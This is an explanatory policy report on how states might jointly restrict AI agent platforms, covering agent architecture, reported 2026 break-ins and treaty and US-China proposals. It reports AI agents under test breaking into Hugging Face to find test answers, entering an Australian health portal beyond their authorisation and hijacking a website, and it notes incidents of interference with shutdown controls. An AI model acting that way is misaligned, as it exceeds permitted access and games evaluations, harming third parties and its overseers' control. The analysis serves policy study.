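# Joint government restrictions on autonomous AI agent platforms: feasibility and precedents

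## What an AI agent platform is and how a government can restrict one

Joint government restrictions on AI agent platforms are measures that two or more states take together to suspend, block, seize or license the services that run AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human direction. For example, a chatbot can list flights to Lisbon, while an agent can also choose one, enter the passenger's details and pay. An agent platform is the service or software package through which people run agents. Some platforms are products of large AI companies and others are free programs that anyone can install, and much of the argument over restrictions depends on that difference.

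Joint government restrictions on AI agent platforms became more urgent in 2026, when agents that OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) was running internally broke into another AI company's systems and an Australian government website.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe the parts of an agent in joint guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). An agent combines a large language model, the kind of AI model that also drives chatbots, with external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. According to the agencies, an agent differs from a chatbot because it can work towards a loosely specified objective, act without continuous human intervention and plan far ahead. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task. Of the attributes the agencies list,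 a regulator has most reason to care about "action and execution privileges", meaning permission to do things in other systems, because a model without them can only produce text.

### The layers behind one booking

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a flight and a hotel for a conference, keep the total under $900, and book both. The controlling software sends this request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns a next step, such as a search on an airline's website. The software carries out the step and sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the trip is booked. Engineers call this software a harness. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, defines it as the scaffolding around a model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *cyber security centres inquiry into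 frontier models and impact on cyber security*. Each of the model's responses takes some computation, which engineers call inference. Training, which produces the model, takes much more.

To finish the job, the agent also needs the user's airline login, a payment card, and probably access to their mailbox for a confirmation code. Then the airline's website has to accept the purchase. Each of these layers has an operator, and a government can give each operator different orders.

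| Layer | Part in the booking | Usual operator | What a government could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each next step | The developer, or whoever runs a copy of a published model | Suspend the model, exclude certain customers, submit it to outside testing, report incidents |
| Controlling software | Runs the loop and calls the tools | A platform company, or programmers who publish the code for free | Obtain a licence, keep logs, build in a stop function, withdraw the service |
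| Computers | Run the software and the model | A cloud company, or the user | Check customers' identity, cut off a named customer, hand over a server |
| Credentials and tools | Open the mailbox, calendar and airline account | Email, identity and software companies | Revoke an agent's access keys, demand proof of the person behind it |
| Payment | Charges the card | Banks, card networks, payment processors | Refuse a named platform's payments, insist on human approval |
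| Target websites | Sell the ticket and the room | Airlines, hotels, booking sites | Turn away or label automated visitors, report break-ins |

The table covers only what an operator could do if ordered; whether a government has the legal power to give such orders depends on its statutes. Many platforms also reach users through app stores and internet providers, which a government can tell to delist or block a service. A supplier or intermediary that many services depend on, and that a government can order to refuse service, is called a chokepoint. An order can also demand information without restricting anything. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, ITWeb reports.

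Restricting different layers has different effects. An order to a model developer disables everything built on that model, including harmless uses such as bookings. An order to a payment company hurts a platform that sells subscriptions but doesn't affect an agent that never buys anything. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* concludes from the incidents of 2026 that an autonomous system's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. A government could therefore make a model much less dangerous without shutting it off, by cutting its access to email and the open internet.

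### Hosted services and self-hosted agents

A hosted service is an agent platform that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers, so the provider can switch it off. This makes it easy for a government to restrict, at least technically. The provider has an address, staff and a bank account, and a single order to it can end every customer's bookings the same afternoon. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its models for all users for 18 days after a US directive about foreign nationals' access, according to Biometric Update.

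A self-hosted agent is one that users run on computers they control, often with openly published software. OpenClaw is the best-known example: a free program that people install on their own machines and connect to a model of their choice. If the travel agent runs on OpenClaw, no platform company sits between the user and the airline. A government can order a code-sharing site to delete the program, but the copies already on people's computers go on working, and others can post them elsewhere. (China has imposed restrictions on OpenClaw all the same.)

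Self-hosted agents can sometimes still be restricted, because many users run the controlling software at home but rent the model from a developer over the internet. The developer can refuse to serve an account if it can tell what the account is being used for.

This last means of control disappears when the user also runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces, stored in ordinary files that anyone with enough hardware can download and run without contacting the developer again. A recall would require every holder to delete every copy, and nobody has a list of the holders. The developer can withdraw its licence and a hosting site can take down its copy, which would slow new downloads and might deter companies that take legal advice, but neither step stops a copy that is already running.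 The largest models need expensive specialised chips, so many people who "self-host" them rent machines from a cloud company, and the government can act through that company. It has far fewer options when a model is small enough to run on a desktop computer.

People defending against cyberattacks also use open models. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into, turned to a Chinese model to analyse the attack after the safety guardrails of proprietary models blocked its requests.

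### The break-ins of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had found an intruder in part of its production infrastructure that week, and that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had touched partners' or customers' data.

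Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been running an internal test of its models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced to measure the most they could do, and the models looked for the test's answers in Hugging Face's database. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release and has since deactivated. The models also got into an account on each of four other online services.

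Governments learned of these events from the companies. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Business Standard reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Revell (2026) wrote in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the matter by July 23.

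The Australian case was earlier and less harmful, but more informative about joint action. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This chronology comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public data as aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

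The Australian government did not detect the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, almost twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email, Information Age reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public later that month while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He complained of OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*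 (2026).

Other cases soon came out. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by September 25 OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, including governments and universities, of unwanted activity by its models. US newspapers named the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI later became faster at giving notice. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors tests in real time, which allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales of a separate intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

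Neither break-in happened on a platform that customers use. The agents at Hugging Face were taking an internal test. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by ITPro that the Medicare access happened "during an internal evaluation", and the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) attributes it to "a non-public OpenAI model" in its *Terms of Reference* for the review that followed. A law that licensed, blocked or even closed every commercial agent platform would not have prevented either break-in. Rules for developers might have helped, covering how they isolate a test, how soon they must report a failure and who pays for the harm. Australia is planning rules of this kind. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government announced plans in November for a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that withhold their models from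 independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, and that its agencies are to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

The incidents are still indirectly relevant to platforms. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the July break-in, though the version under test had weaker safeguards than the commercial one. Advocates of restrictions can fairly ask what happens when a customer removes the commercial safeguards, or when an open-weight model of similar ability has none. But this concern extrapolates from laboratory accidents, and the public record of harm from agents in general is thin. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 cases since 2022, including deleted files, unauthorised financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. That is probably a serious undercount, since OpenAI alone had to notify dozens of parties.

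### Degrees of joint action

A joint crackdown is coordinated action by two or more governments to suspend, block, seize or license agent platforms. Governments can also cooperate on agents in many less restrictive ways.

The mildest step is a shared warning. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the six agencies' joint guidance advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is not binding, and neither are the precautions against AI-driven attacks that Cyber Daily lists from another official alert, such as faster patching and rehearsed emergency plans.

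Incident notification is more demanding, since developers would have to report break-ins by their agents within a fixed time and governments would share the reports with each other. The Medicare affair is the obvious argument for it, and OpenAI has said it would support a mandatory disclosure scheme, according to Infobae. Australia is also helping to develop common international standards for such reports, according to PM&C. Between rivals, notification can serve as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may do. The AI-incident channel between the United States and China is an example.

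Common technical standards would specify how an agent identifies itself, what records it leaves and how someone can suspend it. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecommunications, started a group on identity and trust for agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. According to Biometric Update, a standard cannot determine who must follow it, who checks compliance or what the penalty is for breaking it.

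Governments can begin to restrict AI agent platforms together by issuing parallel national orders. Each government uses its own law, but they agree to issue the same order at about the same time, for instance to block one platform or to require a licence for all platforms. The timing matters because a restricted activity can move to places where the restriction does not apply, which is called leakage. Parallel orders can also be export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or access to foreign countries or persons. A group of producing states that agrees to restrict what its members sell to others is called a supplier club.

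Joint police action targets particular operators. In a takedown, the authorities seize or disable servers, domains or accounts, often in several countries on the same day. When the evidence or the suspect is abroad, police normally have to use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence, seizure or arrest. They also need to suspect a crime, and most agent platforms are lawful businesses. Information Age reported that the Australian Federal Police opened no criminal investigation even after the Medicare breach, saying it had received no formal report of a crime.

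The most far-reaching option would be a treaty with inspections, under which states would bind themselves to common limits and let other parties verify that they comply. Biometric Update reports that in September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as an example of verification. He was speaking of AI safeguards in general, not of an agreement to close agent platforms.

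### Three positions and five questions

There are three camps on joint restrictions. The first wants a binding agreement in which states commit to suspend or license agent platforms under common rules and let other states verify that they comply. The second prefers looser coordination, in which governments warn each other, share incident reports, and align their standards and sometimes their national orders, but each decides for itself whether to shut a service down. The third opposes any joint crackdown and would leave agents to national law and the companies, arguing that a joint effort would miss the agents most worth stopping or do more harm than good.

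They disagree about values, certainly, but a large part of the quarrel concerns five questions of fact.

1. Can a government stop an agent service at all? Every joint measure ends in an order by some national authority, and if such orders fail at home, more signatures will not rescue them.
2. Can police forces shut down online services together, and do the services stay down? Criminal services have provided plenty of practice, though a platform with millions of lawful users is a different target.
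3. Do payment controls and sanctions reach operators whom police cannot? This matters most for platforms in countries that refuse to cooperate.
4. Could states check that others comply? A binding agreement depends heavily on the answer. Looser coordination can live with a good deal of ignorance.
5. Would rival states join and stay in? The United States and China are home to most of the developers of the most advanced AI, so a treaty without either would leave much of the industry outside it, whereas an exchange of incident reports can begin with whichever governments are willing.

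## The case for a binding agreement

People who want a treaty on AI point out that one country's AI can do harm in another. An American company's research task ended with an agent inside an Australian government portal, and Australia had no say in how the company ran the agent. But the people who have worked out a treaty in most detail are worried about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could kill everyone no matter who built it. Their treaty would therefore govern how companies build AI models and would barely regulate the services that run them.

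The fullest case for a binding agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains draft articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues argue that no country can solve the problem alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

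Governments also won't stop without assurance that their rivals will stop too. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they put little faith in voluntary declarations. AI companies have a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

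Finally, Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They point out that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that national measures such as export controls and pre-release tests fall far short because they don't stop companies from building superintelligence.

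Only part of this argument applies to agent platforms. Agents can do harm across borders, and a hosted service that one country bans can rent servers in another. The point about assurance is weaker here. A government that closes a badly secured platform loses some productivity, but it has a reason to act even if its rivals don't, because it protects its own networks. Giving up the race for superintelligence protects a country only if the others stop too.

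### What the 2025 draft would require

**Membership.** The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would need consensus for any new decision, and either country could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would run the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that staff could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Every other state could join, with the same obligations but much less power. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, accept inspections without formal membership, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

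**Computing thresholds.** The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
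| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

These limits are low enough that the developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, could not lawfully train it again from scratch. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computation because it can be measured and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their numbers best guesses. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a ceiling below what states already have.

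**Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.) Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their final facility.

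The figure of 16 comes from the training thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with a cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model without telling anyone, but training a large one would be impractical.

The agreement would restrict some AI research, because limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²³ in two years, and after a little more than four years it would fall below the 10²² threshold and could be trained unmonitored. The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread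 over scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each state would set its own penalties, and the United States and China would interview researchers and could place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Members could normally sell chips to one another, so the draft agreement would work partly as a supplier club that any state could join by accepting inspections. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too, and even block non-members from using AI models over the internet.

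**Violations.** Members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could disrupt or slow the forbidden work by other means, which would be easier because most of the chips would be in known buildings. A dispute process is meant to prevent needless escalation. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange and want states to treat it accordingly, so they probably don't rule out force.

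Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They propose that states begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, then accept more demanding obligations as support grows, as the nuclear powers did. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The incident channel between the United States and China would fit at the very start of this process.

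### How its authors think it could fail

According to Scher and colleagues, precedents show that states can put treaties of this kind into practice, but they don't guarantee that the treaties will work. They acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues worry most about countries that stay outside the agreement and about secret projects run by member states. A leader who suspected such a project might decide that leaving the agreement and racing was safer. That leader could move quickly, because the draft lets members keep their chips. If members destroyed their chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve the chips and accept the shorter warning time, and I think most governments would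 insist on keeping their chips anyway.

Research is perhaps the weakest point. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that, or a new kind of AI that needs few chips, could undermine the thresholds with little warning. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lead author Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative.

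Even if the draft agreement worked, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they expect the alternative to be worse, with perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence.

Timing is the most important problem for agents, because the draft relies on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, states must also control inference, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems across the industry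 were starting to help build their successors. If he is right, the draft as written would leave in service some models that can do the research it forbids.

### What it would do to agent platforms

The draft does a great deal to restrict the creation of new models (development) but very little to restrict what people do with the models they already have (deployment).

If the agreement took effect tomorrow, the travel agent from the previous section could keep booking flights. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop their frontier research but, as Scher notes, they could still serve existing models. Inspectors in their data centres would check that the chips were not being used for forbidden training. They could, for instance, require cables between the chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train a large one. A copy of OpenClaw on a home computer would be outside the system.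 Scher and colleagues also accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using open-weight models that are already public, and would only prevent large modifications to them.

The agreement would affect platforms later, when the better models they were counting on failed to arrive. The cap on further training would also limit them, since developers teach models much of their skill with tools after the initial training. It is unclear whether the agreement would cover the software that controls an agent. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting that don't change a model's parameters, yet the commentary includes better inference algorithms among the advances to prohibit. A programmer who gave an old model a much better planning routine might not know whether she had broken the law.

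The draft's effect on the break-ins of 2026 would have depended on when it came into force. If it had been in force by the end of 2025, OpenAI very probably could not have built GPT-5.6 Sol, because models near the frontier already exceeded the ceiling. If it had come into force after the model's release, OpenAI could have kept the model, and testing its hacking skills would have counted as permitted inference.

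A treaty meant to control agent platforms would need clauses that the draft lacks:

- A definition of the regulated service. Computation won't do, because an agent and a chatbot can run on the same model, so the definition would have to turn on permissions.
- A licence for hosted platforms, and a duty on the host country to suspend one when its agents attack targets in another member state. Some neutral body would have to hear appeals, or governments would use the clause against each other's companies.
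- A list of approved models, with chips in declared facilities set to run nothing else. Scher includes this among his 28 ways to verify a research ban, and it could equally keep an unsafe agent model out of commercial data centres.
- Monitoring of what models do while they run. Scher proposes this to catch forbidden research. Looking for cyberattacks would mean inspecting ordinary customers' traffic, including their email and travel plans.
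- Rules for developers' internal tests, where the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins began.
- A ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of ability.

Even all six together would not reach a capable open-weight model already downloaded to a small private cluster. They would also require much more intrusive checks than a register of chips does, because inspectors would have to judge what software is doing.

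### Weaker forms of the demand

Far more people support slowing AI than support this draft. On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

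The signatories make the same point about assurance as the treaty does: every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. But they ask for much less. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they don't ask any government to use those tools now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request as preparation in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The request sets no threshold and doesn't call for a treaty, so signing it required little commitment. It still matters that so many insiders confirm the pressure they work under.

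The letter gives even weaker support for action against agent platforms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers create AI above a given level of ability, which is a restriction on development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take pacing seriously but are not sure it is worth its downsides. They want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally to speed it up. A government that followed their advice would probably have more agent platforms.

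Amodei's September essay is more directly about agents. One of his two reasons for slowing down is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

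That last step is a call for diplomacy, with no draft text or penalties. Amodei says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He doesn't propose closing or licensing agent platforms either, although the evaluators would examine how companies deploy their models as well as how they train them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

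In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The 2025 draft treaty would give China a veto on the council and fairly free access to chips in return for stopping, while Amodei would withhold the chips and ask for less restraint. The draft also allows for giving up the American lead, whereas he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

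## The case for looser coordination, and what governments have agreed so far

Supporters of looser coordination want governments to start with what they can agree on now, such as shared warnings, common standards or parallel orders. They may like the idea of a treaty but think it is out of reach.

War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on national security, gives several reasons for looser coordination. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new arms control. AI also has so many civilian uses that cheating would be hard to detect, and governments don't want to disclose what their systems can do. No one knows how much military advantage AI will eventually bring, so a government that accepted limits today couldn't tell how much it was giving up.

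Specialists in both countries are similarly pessimistic. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and would start with narrow subjects, such as safety testing, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

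But governments that distrust each other can still want to avoid the same accident. An American participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing says that it rests on mutual interest rather than trust (Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026)). The main shared interest is in not mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Agents make that mistake easier to make because they can break into foreign computers without anyone ordering it. Besides the Australian case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. German officials were unlikely to suspect an act of war, but Chinese officials might have suspected one if the website had belonged to a Chinese power company. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international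 security, warns that rivals could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before they need to. Scher and colleagues would take similar steps on the way to their treaty, while supporters of looser coordination think these steps are worthwhile even if no further agreement follows.

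### What the Cold War hotline did

The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to nuclear war. According to War on the Rocks, the US government sent messages to Moscow over it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises.

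The hotline placed no limits on what either country could do. Neither had to give up warheads, keep its forces out of the Middle East or tell the truth in its messages. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement went a little further by setting rules for how American and Soviet warships and aircraft should behave near each other, but it didn't limit how many ships either country could build.

The use of the hotline that most resembles an AI alert came on October 31, 2016, when President Obama warned President Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the US election. In that case, the victim contacted the government it blamed. An AI incident channel is also supposed to let a government volunteer that something from its own country has gone wrong. That is harder because it means admitting fault to a rival, possibly before the rival has noticed anything.

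Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, calls for states to share information about their armed forces. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing this information.

### What the United States and China have agreed

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the talks of September 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control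 any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted.

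By September 26, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments had announced an agreement in separate statements. The table compares the wording of those statements as War on the Rocks and The Straits Times reported it.

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse |
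| Alert channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may just be branding. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, though the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The term could still cause trouble, because an official who read it in the specialists' sense could argue that none of the break-ins of 2026 would have required a call.

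CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It is unclear how much of the alert system they had settled, because a week later Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described it as something the United States was going to propose.

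On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement didn't list model testing as a subject.

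Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what minimal meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

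Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

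It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date, EconoTimes reported. Trump and Xi talked about AI two days later, and either government could count that as the exchange. But officials do not seem to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. The Board of Trade, which the two leaders also set up in 2026, met by video on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

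The governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the alert channel, or what either government should do after an alert, though any emergency line needs all three. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

### Guidance among allies, and the wider forums

Allies have produced a more detailed text, but not a stronger one. Agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote joint guidance on agents, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security posted in July 2026. The contributors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of the other four countries.

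The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. For the agent that books a trip, they might look like this:

- Privilege: the agent can read the whole mailbox when it needs only one confirmation code.
- Design and configuration: the platform keeps the airline password where other programs can find it.
- Behaviour: the agent meets the $900 limit by a route its user never intended, such as exploiting a fault in the airline's website.
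- Structure: the agent passes a wrong date to a second agent, which books the wrong hotel night.
- Accountability: after a bad purchase, nobody can work out which component made the decision.

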